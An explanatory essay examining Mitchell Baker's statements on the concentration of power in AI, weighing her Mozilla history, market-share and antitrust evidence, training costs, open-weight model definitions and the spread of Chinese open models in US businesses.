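# Mitchell Baker on the concentration of power in AI

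## Who Mitchell Baker is and what she has said about AI

Mitchell Baker is an American lawyer and technology executive who co-founded Mozilla, the organisation behind the web browser Firefox, and worked there for more than 25 years. Since 2023 she has also spoken and written about artificial intelligence. She argues that a few large companies control AI, much as a few companies came to control the web, and that open alternatives must exist and succeed. This is one version of a wider concern about the concentration of power, where a few organisations decide what technology exists, who may use it and on what terms.

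Baker's known statements on the subject are a handful of interviews, talks and short texts dating from February 2023 to the spring of 2025. Some are much better evidence of her views than others. She has not written a book or a long paper on the subject.

### From Netscape to Mozilla

Baker started out as a corporate lawyer who handled software licences. In *Mitchell Baker* (2019), an interview with the software engineering magazine Increment, she recalled clients bringing her early free software licences and asking what they would owe if they used the code. Her answers astonished them, and they wondered why anybody would give software away on such terms.

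She then worked for Netscape, the company whose browser brought the web to the general public. In 1998 Netscape published the browser's source code. Baker's FOSDEM speaker biography, *Mitchell Baker*, describes her as "instrumental" in that decision. She wrote the licence for the release, the Mozilla Public License. Later she wrote the Mozilla Manifesto (2007), a list of principles for the internet, and an addendum to it (2018).

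In *What FLOSS Means in the AI World*, a talk at the open source developers' conference FOSDEM, Baker (2025) recalled that early versions of Mozilla's licence had an unusually strong clause on copyright. She reasoned that individual programmers rarely hold patents but usually own the copyright in what they write, so the clause gave them some standing against companies. No other project did the same, and she eventually dropped the clause so that Mozilla's licence would work alongside everyone else's. She told the audience that this had been painful.

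After AOL bought Netscape, Baker answered to the company's managers while also leading Mozilla, a volunteer project with its own goals. Her employer eventually fired her because the two roles conflicted. She carried on as a volunteer, and Mozilla left AOL to become an independent nonprofit. Baker chaired the Mozilla Foundation for many years and twice ran its main company, the Mozilla Corporation, the second time until February 2024.

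The Mozilla Foundation, a tax-exempt nonprofit, owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox and pays taxes. The Foundation's board elects the Corporation's board, which chooses the chief executive. In early 2023 Baker was both chair of the Foundation and chief executive of the Corporation, as she explained to the journalist Nilay Patel in *Erase browser history*, an episode of the podcast *Decoder*. Mozilla's leaders created the Corporation partly because Firefox had begun to earn money from search engines and they did not want a fight with the US tax authority over how a nonprofit may earn revenue. Baker dislikes the label "for-profit" for the Corporation because its only owner seeks public benefit rather than the highest return.

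Most of the money, though, came from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. In the interview, Baker agreed that $450 million was close to the value of that deal, and said perhaps 15 percent of Mozilla's income came from other sources. She was therefore warning about a few large companies while running an organisation that depended on one of them. She did not hide this, and told Patel she found it frustrating when people took Mozilla for Google's mouthpiece.

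### Models, weights and openness

An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run and adjust the model, while other people have to send requests to a machine that somebody else controls.

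Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, but they can download an open-weight model's weights and run it themselves, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. According to a Fortune (2025) article for small businesses, open models are free to use and can run offline, so a business can keep private data on its own computers, while proprietary models often perform better but run on an outside provider's servers.

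The word "open" comes from open source software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and share. An older movement prefers the name "free software", by which its members mean freedom, not price. GNU Project's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* criticises the open source camp for caring mainly about practical advantage. Baker often says FLOSS, for free/libre and open source software, a term that covers both camps. Their licences also differ. Some licences from Berkeley and MIT let people do almost anything with the code, while the GNU General Public License requires anything a programmer combines with the code to carry the same licence.

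These ideas are hard to apply to AI. A programmer can work out what a browser does by reading its source code, but can learn very little from reading a model's billions of weights, and rebuilding a model from scratch also requires its training data. Developers therefore disagree about what "open source AI" should require. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, has published a definition for AI that does not require developers to release the training data itself. Some people in Baker's own community think this is too lax. According to Fortune, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models fell somewhat short of even that definition.

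### Her statements on AI, 2023 to 2025

AI was a side topic when Baker spoke to Patel in February 2023. Microsoft had just put the technology behind ChatGPT into its Bing search engine, and she thought generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, might loosen a browser market that had been stuck for years. She also expected Mozilla to build some of it into its products. She used the phrase "concentration of power" in the interview to talk about operating systems, whose owners also control how browsers reach people, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a remark about AI. The interview is good evidence because it is available as a full transcript, including the questions. The transcript does contain one probable error. It has Baker promising that Mozilla "will" make an OpenAI-sized investment, meaning billions of dollars, when she almost certainly meant "won't".

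In October 2023 Baker signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose signatories held that openness makes AI safer. Her name is eleventh on a list that grew to 1,821. The wording is reliable, but it is the group's, and the signatories noted that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open source AI. The statement therefore shows what Baker was willing to endorse, but little about how she would have put it.

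The weakest evidence of Baker's views concerns whether AI threatens humanity's survival. On 6 December 2023 she talked with Isabelle Kumar, a former Euronews anchor, at a Geneva conference held by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. The only written record is Digital Watch's *In Conversation with Mitchell Baker* (2023), which an AI tool produced from a recording. Baker spoke for half an hour, more than 5,000 words, and the tool reduced this to a list of "arguments". One entry under her name is that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. The list does not show whether she asserted this, conceded it or was answering a question about it.

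The tool may also have mixed up the two speakers, since the summary lists an opinion that "Mitchell believes" among Kumar's arguments. UNCTAD's *The Geneva Vision on the Future of the Digital Economy* praises the tool's accuracy, but the summary carries a disclaimer that nobody can guarantee its accuracy. The recording would settle the matter, but no public copy has turned up.

On 8 February 2024 Baker stepped down as chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation and returned to being its executive chair. Accounts of the reason differ. Diane Brady's *Fortune* article *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy* (2024) reported that Baker was leaving the post "to focus on AI and internet safety". Baker's own announcement on the Mozilla blog has one sentence about AI, in which she observed that "everyone battles to own the future of AI". She wrote that she would do more to represent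 Mozilla in public on policy, open source and community, and to get Mozilla's organisations to act as one, but she did not list AI as an area of work. Nor does AI come up in the remarks Brady quoted, which concern public trust, better products and business models that feed on outrage. AI may well have been part of her reason, since she could hardly have discussed technology policy in 2024 without it, but the claim that she resigned to work on AI rests on a reporter's paraphrase.

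*For the sake of our digital future, open source must win*, published in Mozilla's annual report for 2024, was Baker's first signed text with a real argument about AI. She wrote that a few big companies control the technology, and compared the situation with the software industry of the 1990s. She was on sabbatical at the time. The essay counts for more than the Joint Statement because she signed it, but it is also corporate reporting, and much of it is about Firefox and Mozilla's advertising business.

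The FOSDEM talk of February 2025 is the best source. It runs to about 45 minutes with questions, and nearly all of it is about AI. Baker explains why she thinks open source developers cannot stay out of AI and what they should bring to it from their own past. The text is an automatic transcript and is very bad in places. It renders FLOSS as "flaws", so that her refrain becomes "flaws must win", and the GNU GPL as "the Gnugie pale". Anyone who knows the vocabulary can correct nearly all of these mishearings. When a member of the audience asked how to tell whether a model is really open, Baker said she was giving "a personal view now, not a Mozilla view". In the rest of the talk it is harder to separate her views from Mozilla's, because she still held her posts there and used several of its projects as examples.

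She gave up those posts the same month. In Mozilla's announcement, a colleague wrote that she was leaving the boards of both the Foundation and the Corporation, and also named open source AI as one of the organisation's investments. In *Building a better world through technology*, a post on her personal site, Baker (2025) wrote that Mozilla would now concentrate on managing its portfolio of organisations. Her own approach would be "quite different", she wrote, and she wanted to work with new grassroots projects. Her post repeats the slogan "open must win" several times but does not mention AI. Neither text is good evidence of a quarrel over AI.

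Two short posts followed in March 2025. In *Topic areas for building a better world through technology* (Baker, 2025), she applied the slogan to AI in one sentence, called it "a huge topic" and said she expected to write more. In *Global AI Summit on Africa* (Baker, 2025), she announced that she would speak at a summit in Kigali in early April, on a panel about health, open source and AI. The subject was relevant to her role as a board member of OpenMRS, which makes open source medical records software. She wrote the post on her way to the summit, so it doesn't show what she told the audience.

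No statement by Baker on AI from late 2025 or 2026 has been found. At FOSDEM she had described OpenAI as "increasingly closed", but by August of that year the company had released open-weight models. It is unknown whether that changed her opinion of OpenAI or of the industry.

Some recent statements by Mozilla's current leaders sound enough like Baker that readers could easily attribute them to her. In January 2026 Mozilla published its AI strategy, *Owners, not renters*, which warns of a future in which intelligence is "something you rent". In June Mozilla's president, Mark Surman (2026), wrote in *Mozilla President* about an open source "rebel alliance" that could break Big Tech's grip on AI. A month later its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, contrasted Washington's urge to control AI with Beijing's use of open source models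 to spread Chinese technology abroad. Baker had left Mozilla's boards almost a year before the earliest of these appeared, and none of them can be taken as a statement of her own view.

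## The claim that a few companies control AI, and the comparison with the web

Baker uses the idea of concentrated power in three senses, and she doesn't say when she switches between them. Sometimes she means that only a few companies supply a technology, which economists call market concentration. Sometimes she means control of distribution, which includes the operating systems, app stores and default settings through which software reaches people. Her remark to Patel about the "concentration of power" used this second sense and was about browsers. At other times she is worried about who owns the tools people think with.

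The companies that develop AI are not always the ones that control how it reaches people. Apple sets the rules for browsers on the iPhone without being a leading developer of AI models, while OpenAI built the best-known chatbot without having its own phone or operating system. Evidence that AI has few suppliers therefore doesn't show whether anyone controls how it reaches people.

### The external brain

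The worry about thinking tools comes from a story Baker told early in her FOSDEM talk. At an event in Silicon Valley, a prominent man in the industry, whom she didn't name, described the personal AI he expected everyone to have, an "external brain" that would hear whatever its user heard and remember what the user forgot. The user could ask it for a good idea they'd had while chatting with a friend last week, or ask what connection they had sensed between today's conversation and an earlier one.

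Baker thought this very likely and "actually really exciting". But she said "Microsoft can't own that or Google or Sam Altman" (who runs OpenAI), because such tools are so entwined with who people are and how they operate. At the end of the talk, she said AI is closer to our thinking than social media is.

Baker mostly left the harm unstated, but it is easy to infer. The owner of the external brain would hold a record of nearly everything its customer had said or heard. The owner's designers would also decide which memories and connections the customer sees, and a person who has stopped remembering things unaided would struggle to notice an omission. Losing the account would mean losing part of one's memory. The closest present-day example in the talk is a small photo storage business whose customers pay two or three dollars a month so that nobody uses their pictures to train AI or to watch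 them. Baker pointed out that anyone who follows your photo stream learns a lot about your life.

More competition would not remove this problem. If fifty companies sold external brains, each customer would still be thinking with something that belonged to somebody else. Competition would make it easier to leave, provided people could take their memories with them, but Baker asked for "systems that we own", which has little to do with the number of suppliers. It is the most distinctive part of her case and the one that depends most on a prediction. The prediction at least fairly describes what the industry wants. Amit Mehta (2025), the federal judge in *United States v. Google LLC*, found that AI companies were trying to turn their chatbots into a "super assistant" that could help with any task.

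### The argument laid out

Baker has never set out her argument formally. Pieced together from the interview, the essay and the talk, it has four premises:

1. A few companies control AI.
2. The web began open, and a few companies then centralised it.
3. The same causes are at work in AI.
4. Today's models are expensive because wealthy founders chose an expensive design, and other designs are possible.

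She concludes that open alternatives must exist and must win. This conclusion depends on the premise about cost, because if only a company with billions to spend could ever build a useful model, open source developers could not win.

### How few companies, and how much control?

In her 2024 annual report essay, Baker described "a power imbalance in the AI industry" like the one in the software industry of the 1990s. She wrote that newcomers can hardly enter the market without a lot of money for computing power.

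The list of leading AI companies is short. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the industry, named six American ones in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Even fewer companies dominate the supply of computing. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud businesses, which rent computers to others.

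Companies had to disclose some figures on consumer assistants in court. By OpenAI's calculation, which Mehta cited, ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the US market in December 2024, against 7 percent for Google's Gemini and 3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Google estimated that in late March 2025 ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI over 200 million, Gemini 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. ChatGPT's share of these queries was roughly 71 percent.

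Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. OpenAI's market-share figures give a score of about 7,300, and Google's query counts give a little over 5,000. Both scores are rough. Google was a defendant with good reason to look small, and its count for Gemini leaves out the AI answers that appear in ordinary Google searches. The figures also date from early 2025, and the industry changes quickly, so they don't show who leads in 2026.

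Mehta looked at the same evidence and found the generative AI market "highly competitive", citing numerous new entrants, plenty of capital and a constant struggle for the lead in quality. Both views can be right, because a company can have most of a market and still be in danger of losing it. Nobody would have said this of Microsoft's hold on desktop computers in the 1990s. A large market share therefore doesn't prove the "control" that Baker describes. But Mehta's point about capital fits her account, since she never denied that rich newcomers could get in.

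Her claim is stronger for computing than for chatbots. Two chatbot companies may compete with each other while both depend on a cloud provider that also sells a chatbot. In research Mozilla published in 2024, Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley of the Open Markets Institute warned that a handful of companies hold the computing power, data and cloud infrastructure that developers need, and that these companies' deals with smaller AI companies often escape the usual competition controls. Mozilla commissioned the research and already held this view, so it is not independent support for Baker. But the dependence it describes is real, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reliance on their backers is a good example.

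### How the open web closed

Baker makes two historical comparisons, the first encouraging and the second a warning. Commercial software in the 1990s was mostly closed, and open source then broke into the market. The web started out open and became more closed.

She also gives two explanations for what went wrong with the web. To Patel, she mainly blamed the owners of operating systems. Microsoft had used Windows to push its browser, Internet Explorer, and authorities in the United States and Europe found this illegal. Then Apple built the iPhone as a closed system when it had hardly any of the phone market. She argued that antitrust rules are not set up for that situation, and that by the time Apple became dominant, its closed system was already in place. When she gave the interview, Apple required every browser on the iPhone to use Apple's engine, the part that turns code into a page on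 the screen, so Mozilla couldn't offer its full product there. She complained that even after people choose another default browser, links may still open in something else.

At FOSDEM, Baker partly blamed open source developers. She said they had built many of the web's parts but, apart from WordPress, had never made it easy to build a website, so small businesses used Facebook pages. Nor had they produced a common way for people to identify themselves online, so people log in with Facebook or Google. Each project solved its own problem well, but nobody had joined them together. She had told Patel that the problem with relying on Facebook was that "information goes in but doesn't come out".

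Competition also played a part. Baker admitted that Firefox had become slow and bloated by the time Google's Chrome arrived, and that Chrome was the better technology, built in part by people from Mozilla. Her colleagues were appalled by how much data Google gathered about how people used Chrome. She now thinks developers do need such data, as Google believed, but that Mozilla was right to be appalled. Mozilla took about a decade to find a way of collecting it that the organisation could accept.

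Firefox ended Microsoft's dominance of browsers, but Google then became dominant. An obvious objection is that this history gives little reason to expect a successful open AI to do any better.

In the interview, Baker answered that Firefox never had to dominate. At its height it had perhaps 28 to 30 percent of the market, and she thought this was enough to change how developers built the web. She also noted that most browser code is now open source, except Apple's. But that equally supports the objection, because most other browsers now run on Chromium, an open-source project whose development Google leads. Mozilla's *The future of the web depends on getting this right* describes Firefox's engine, Gecko, as the last cross-platform challenger to Chromium. Power over browsers became concentrated even though most of their code is open. Baker partly conceded this when she warned that an organisation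 shouldn't give up too much of the market, because others can twist what it has built. In 2023, then, she would count a healthy minority share as success, a more modest aim than "must win" suggests.

### Living on Google's money

Mozilla's finances complicate the browser story, because the organisation objects to the power of defaults but earns most of its income by selling the default search position in Firefox. Fortune (2024) found that Google had supplied $510 million of the $593 million in revenue in Mozilla's 2021–2022 accounts, or about 86 percent, which fits what Baker told Patel.

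The US Justice Department had sued Google in 2020 over such deals. Baker told Patel that she couldn't see the sense in tackling Google "by forcing Mozilla to fight against our customers". Mozilla had tried Yahoo as its default search engine for about three years, then gone back to Google, which its users preferred. She said this before the trial, and before the government had set out detailed remedies. The government later asked for a near-total ban on Google's payments for search placement. Baker had left Mozilla's boards by the time the judge heard evidence on that proposal in the spring of 2025.

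Mozilla kept opposing the ban without her. In a brief to the court, Mozilla (2025) called it an "existential threat" that would eliminate about 85 percent of its US revenue, and asked for an exemption for browser developers that do not make devices or operating systems. It also had a decent argument besides self-interest. Independent browsers accounted for 2.3 percent of the US search traffic that Google's contracts covered, and the Justice Department's own expert calculated that banning payments to them would move just 0.6 percent of Google's market share to another search engine.

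If anything, Mozilla illustrates Baker's warning about AI, since the main independent browser engine survives on money from Google, the company it competes with. The episode shows that she would rather keep an independent alternative alive than weaken the dominant company as much as possible. People who think Google's payments are the main problem will find that unconvincing, and may suspect that Mozilla's need for the money influenced her reasoning.

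Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and announced the remedies in September 2025. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains, he banned exclusive contracts, limited default deals to one year and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. He let Google keep Chrome. He also let it go on paying for defaults, because he feared that a ban would do substantial and sometimes "crippling" harm to the companies that receive the money. Mozilla had asked only for an exemption for small browsers, but the ruling also let Apple, which receives as much as $20 billion a year, keep its payments.

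Both sides have appealed. The remedies took effect in February 2026, but according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google had not had to hand over any data by May because nobody had settled the terms. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google argues in its appeal that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it was best for their users and paid them most.

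Government lawyers want the payment ban reconsidered. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October, they argue that Mehta never determined whether restoring competition required one. Mozilla has also filed a brief in the appeal. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides have asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, so the rule that keeps Mozilla solvent is still in doubt.

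### Are the same causes at work in AI?

Distribution matters in AI, and Baker noticed this early. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people could move up the waiting list by making Microsoft's Edge their default browser. Patel thought this might be fair, since Microsoft was giving away a good feature. Baker asked, "Why is that okay?" She objected that few other companies were in a privileged enough position to do the same.

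More deals like this have followed. Mehta found that Google had agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote Gemini. Perplexity, a much smaller company, got its app onto new Motorola phones, but not onto the home screen, and users couldn't open it by voice. Mehta extended his ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app to keep Google from carrying its dominance in search into AI.

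But OpenAI, which had the largest share in his figures, had no operating system. It signed up partners, including Apple and Microsoft, but ChatGPT was famous before most of those deals. Google had Android and Chrome and was still far behind in early 2025. These facts are a serious problem for the claim that AI is repeating the history of the browser.

Distribution may matter more later, as the products become alike and people stop trying new ones. OpenAI evidently wants its own channel, and launched a browser in October 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) describes a month of testing it and its rivals, during which reporters ran into bugs and thought Chrome was in little danger. That was a year ago, but it fits Baker's earlier point that browser habits are so strong that people switch only for something really significant.

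The other big cause in AI is that large models have been very expensive from the start. The early web has no good parallel, because in 1995 anyone with a cheap computer could put up a web page, and the gatekeepers came later. Baker knows this, so she has to argue that the cost of AI was avoidable.

### Was the cost a choice?

At FOSDEM, Baker said it was "no accident" that ChatGPT's architecture requires vast wealth. She argued that OpenAI came out of Silicon Valley and that its founders were billionaires and other very successful people, including members of the "PayPal mafia", the entrepreneurs who got rich from that payments company. She thought they had naturally built something only people like themselves could afford. In her view, generative AI did not have to be built that way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just proved it.

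This account of the history is shaky. ChatGPT is built on the transformer, a way of processing text that Google researchers published in 2017 and that Mehta calls the backbone of modern language models, so OpenAI's founders did not invent it to keep poorer people out. DeepSeek's models are also transformers, which makes them poor evidence that a different architecture would have been cheaper. Baker seems to be using "architecture" loosely to mean the whole approach of making models ever bigger.

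That version of her claim is more plausible. The AI Now Institute also thinks it is no coincidence that a "bigger-is-better" approach suits companies that already own the data and the computers. But it adds that, around 2012, researchers realised they could get much better results just by using more of both. Baker talks about why rich companies had a reason to like this expensive method, but not about the fact that it worked.

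DeepSeek supports her argument, though less strongly than she suggested. She gave no figures. In the technical report on its V3 model, released in December 2024, the company put the training cost at about $5.6 million. It multiplied roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total covers only the final training run and, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also doesn't show what the company spent on salaries or on buying chips. DeepSeek also had a wealthy parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

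A fair comparison is hard to find. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. That would make V3 about twenty times cheaper, but he and DeepSeek probably weren't counting the same things. AI Now reported in 2025 that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic had spent $5.6 billion, but those sums cover entire companies, so comparing them with the cost of one training run would greatly exaggerate DeepSeek's savings.

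DeepSeek published its methods, so its richer competitors could use them too, and a company with fifty times as many chips can get more out of them. Cheaper training doesn't obviously help more people build the best model, even though it lets more of them build a good one. Baker is right that generative AI does not require OpenAI's budget, but she has not shown that a company can stay among the leaders without it.

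Baker's second defence, which I suspect is the better one, is that open source always took a lot of work and money too. Linux took a decade of work. AOL spent "probably hundreds of millions of dollars" on Mozilla before it had launched anything. In the early days any Mozilla developer could write code on a laptop, but turning the code into a tested product took big, expensive machines from Sun Microsystems. Baker's last fight with AOL, over who would pay for those machines, lasted 18 months.

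Mozilla's story corrects the romantic idea that volunteers make open source software for nothing. But the project depended on money from AOL, then one of the largest internet companies in the world, and later from Google. If open AI follows the same path, it will need backers of that size. So far the most likely have been companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, which have their own reasons for giving models away.

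## What Baker means by open alternatives, and whether they would spread power

Baker opened and closed her FOSDEM talk with the slogan "FLOSS must win", but she never defined winning. She then said "There have to be open alternatives", a request as modest as her hopes for Firefox had been. In her March 2025 post on topic areas, she also gave the reason, which was that public benefit would then be "magnified".

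Baker said people should be able to "see and understand and tune and test and reproduce" the alternatives, and should own them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can test the model without its maker knowing, and can tune it by training it a little further on their own examples. They can also keep running it after the maker has gone bankrupt or decided to stop offering it, which covers most of what owning a model could mean. Reproducing the model also takes its training data and code, and seeing and understanding how it works is harder still.

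Her 2024 annual report essay blurs this last point. Baker called today's AI systems "black boxes" and went straight on to criticise closed systems "based on secrecy", as if secrecy were the only cause. A member of the FOSDEM audience told her that you can open up Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and still not see much inside.

### Her programme

The first item in Baker's FOSDEM plan was a shared definition. Open source developers spent years fighting over licences before they accepted that several different ones could count as open. After that they could "speak with one voice to the world", and Baker credits the agreement with getting open source written into EU law. She expects the same quarrel over AI and hopes it will also end in agreement.

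She also wanted the older communities to take in the new AI developers. Mozilla had run a programme called Builders for small open AI projects, and she found its participants deeply committed to openness but inexperienced. Many knew little about the web or about running a community, and they were astonished when strangers turned up to improve code they had published. The maintainers who keep widely used software working were burning out, and she admitted that nobody had yet found a good way to support them.

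Public money was another item. Some governments have begun contributing to OpenMRS, the medical records project, because they run national health systems. Everyone is still working out how a government should behave as a member of an open source community. *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* (Slater and Masiello, 2023) describes a precedent in AI called BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together. They trained it for 117 days on a French research supercomputer, with a grant worth about €3 million.

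Baker's examples of working products came from Mozilla. Llamafile packs a language model into a single file that runs on an ordinary computer. Common Voice collects voice recordings in many languages, which developers can use to build speech software. Firefox's translation feature runs on the user's own machine, without having to send the page to a company's servers. Baker pointed out that the first two aren't consumer products. All three are useful, but none would help train a large model. Apart from public money, she said little about where the computing power for that would come from.

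In *The ethos of open source*, an April 2025 post that doesn't mention AI, Baker (2025) wrote that open source has "won" as a way of making software but that this "isn't enough for the future". She was most interested in the "right to fork", which lets people who dislike how a project is run copy the code and take it in another direction. This gives them a way to correct wrongs, though she conceded that businesses have learned to weaken the right by surrounding open code with other systems. She wanted to revive an ethos of "participation, opportunity, security and choice".

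Forking is also harder in AI. Slater and Masiello point out that programmers can change anything in open source code, but people who build on a finished model are stuck with choices its makers made during training. A modified version of Llama, for example, still reflects choices Meta made when training the original.

### How much must a developer publish?

The Open Source Initiative defines open source AI as a system that anyone may use for any purpose without asking permission, and may also study, modify and share. The developer has to supply three things to make those freedoms real:

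- the model's parameters, such as its weights;
- the complete code for training and running it;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires data information to include a description of all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it. In its answers to questions about the definition, the organisation goes further and asks for "all legally shareable data". Either way, a developer may withhold data that it can't lawfully share, provided it describes that data.

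A good argument for this exception is that a hospital may be able to train a model on patients' records but can hardly publish them. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that helps institutions manage open source, put "We want medical Open Source AI" on its slides about the definition. All Things Open, which runs a conference for open source developers, argues that a detailed enough description of the data makes a model reproducible without anyone breaking the law.

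The objection is that somebody who reads a description of a million medical records still doesn't have the records. They could build a similar model from other patients' data, but they couldn't check whether errors in the original data caused the original model's mistakes.

Mozilla endorsed the definition. Speaking for herself, Baker hoped it was "a moment in time" that reflected how little open data developers had to work with, and that the community would later ask for more. She suggested reproducibility as the practical test and said "you need the data" to meet it. Both sides appeal to reproducibility but disagree about whether a good description of the data is enough. Baker didn't press the point very hard. When the questioner proposed an automatic "open check" that would send a model a series of prompts, she replied that people would have to try different methods and learn by doing.

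Llama meets neither standard. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and it forbids certain uses, so people aren't free to use the model for any purpose. Meta also hasn't published the training data. The OSPO Alliance lists Llama among the systems that don't comply.

DeepSeek's R1 model comes much closer, since its weights carry the permissive MIT licence. Baker described the release as having "an MIT license across the board", but DeepSeek did not release the training data. People can freely use, change and share R1 but cannot rebuild it, so it fails both her test and the official definition.

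OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, passes both, because the institute publishes the data and training code along with the weights. Anyone is allowed to reproduce a large OLMo model, but few can afford the many expensive chips needed to do it.

### Are Meta and DeepSeek allies?

Baker knew that the most useful open models came from companies her audience distrusted. She said Meta was clearly not aligned with open source values in many areas, yet for 18 months to two years it had provided "the biggest asset in open". Once developers had Meta's Llama, they got language models running on laptops, then phones, then the Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. She asked whether such companies were allies, "frenemies" or enemies.

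DeepSeek puzzled her in a different way. She thought its founder's remarks about openness sounded "a lot like us", but in the United States any conversation about the company turned to China. She summed up an article by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "our open source must win", then asked what that meant.

She didn't answer either question. She predicted that some developers would happily use Llama because it works and others would refuse to touch it, and she asked how they would treat one another. That is a sensible question for holding a coalition together. But an ally that gives away a model this year may not give away the next one, and her programme doesn't protect anyone from that.

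### Who gains from an open model?

The best-known case against Baker's hopes comes from David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they accept that the most open AI systems have real benefits, since outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on them, but deny that this makes the industry democratic or competitive. They argue that a few rich companies still hold the resources needed to build a large model from scratch, or to run one for millions of people, whatever licence the model carries.

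They also argue that openness can help those companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the free toolkits most AI developers have used. When outsiders use a company's toolkit to improve a model, the company can easily add the improvement to its products. A company that calls its models open also gains a good argument against regulation.

An episode from July 2026 fits this account. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had published an open letter about open source, and asked whether they meant it. In the same week, TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) described the largest American technology companies as resisting broad limits on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computers, so both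 can earn money from a model that somebody else gives away. This doesn't make the companies' arguments wrong, but it's hard to see them as opponents of concentrated power.

Slater and Masiello came to the milder conclusion that open alternatives "shape and constrain" powerful companies but don't necessarily make a market less concentrated. One of their examples is Firefox. Another is Android, whose code is open, although Google largely controls its development and governments around the world have brought competition cases over it. Neither example makes Google look good, though Slater worked on public policy there for 15 years. He and Masiello thought a lot would depend on whether smaller developers could make models that were good enough for most purposes, even if the giants still made the best ones.

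Since they wrote that in June 2023, a good deal of evidence has emerged that open-weight models are good enough for many purposes, most of it about Chinese models. *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (The Wire China, November 2025) reported Alibaba's own count of more than 170,000 models based on Qwen, its open-weight family. Univa, a South Korean company, said Qwen had helped it cut costs by 30 percent.

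The USCC, which advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, published a lower figure in *Two Loops* (2026). According to a summary by longform.social, the paper counted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese laboratories also made seven of the site's ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025.

Counts like these are weak evidence of real use, since a hobbyist can upload a slightly altered model that nobody runs. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, measures how much text the models process. According to a 2026 news story that ArcaMax carried, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that month were Chinese. This is better evidence, although developers who shop around on OpenRouter probably care more about price than companies that contract directly with OpenAI do.

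### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported their finding that companies use the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairmen's examples were Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

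According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on the computers of US-based service providers. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

Airbnb's use of Alibaba's model supports Baker's argument more than anything she said herself. Alibaba can't raise the price of a model that Airbnb already has, or switch it off, and Airbnb can use it without Alibaba seeing customers' conversations. This gives Airbnb much more control than it would have over a closed model. The example also supports Widder, West and Whittaker, because Airbnb still depends on somebody else's computers.

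In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, the chairmen treated the Chinese models as a threat, comparing them to the cheap Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later had to spend $5 billion removing. They wrote that state funds and subsidised computing keep the developers going through heavy losses, and that the licence terms are already changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. So far there has only been talk of this, including similar talk heard by an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026).

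The comparison with telecoms equipment is weak in one respect, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker does. The comparison is stronger when a business also needs next year's model. The chairmen also pointed out that people can adapt and rename a model until nobody remembers where it came from, while its original training still affects how it behaves.

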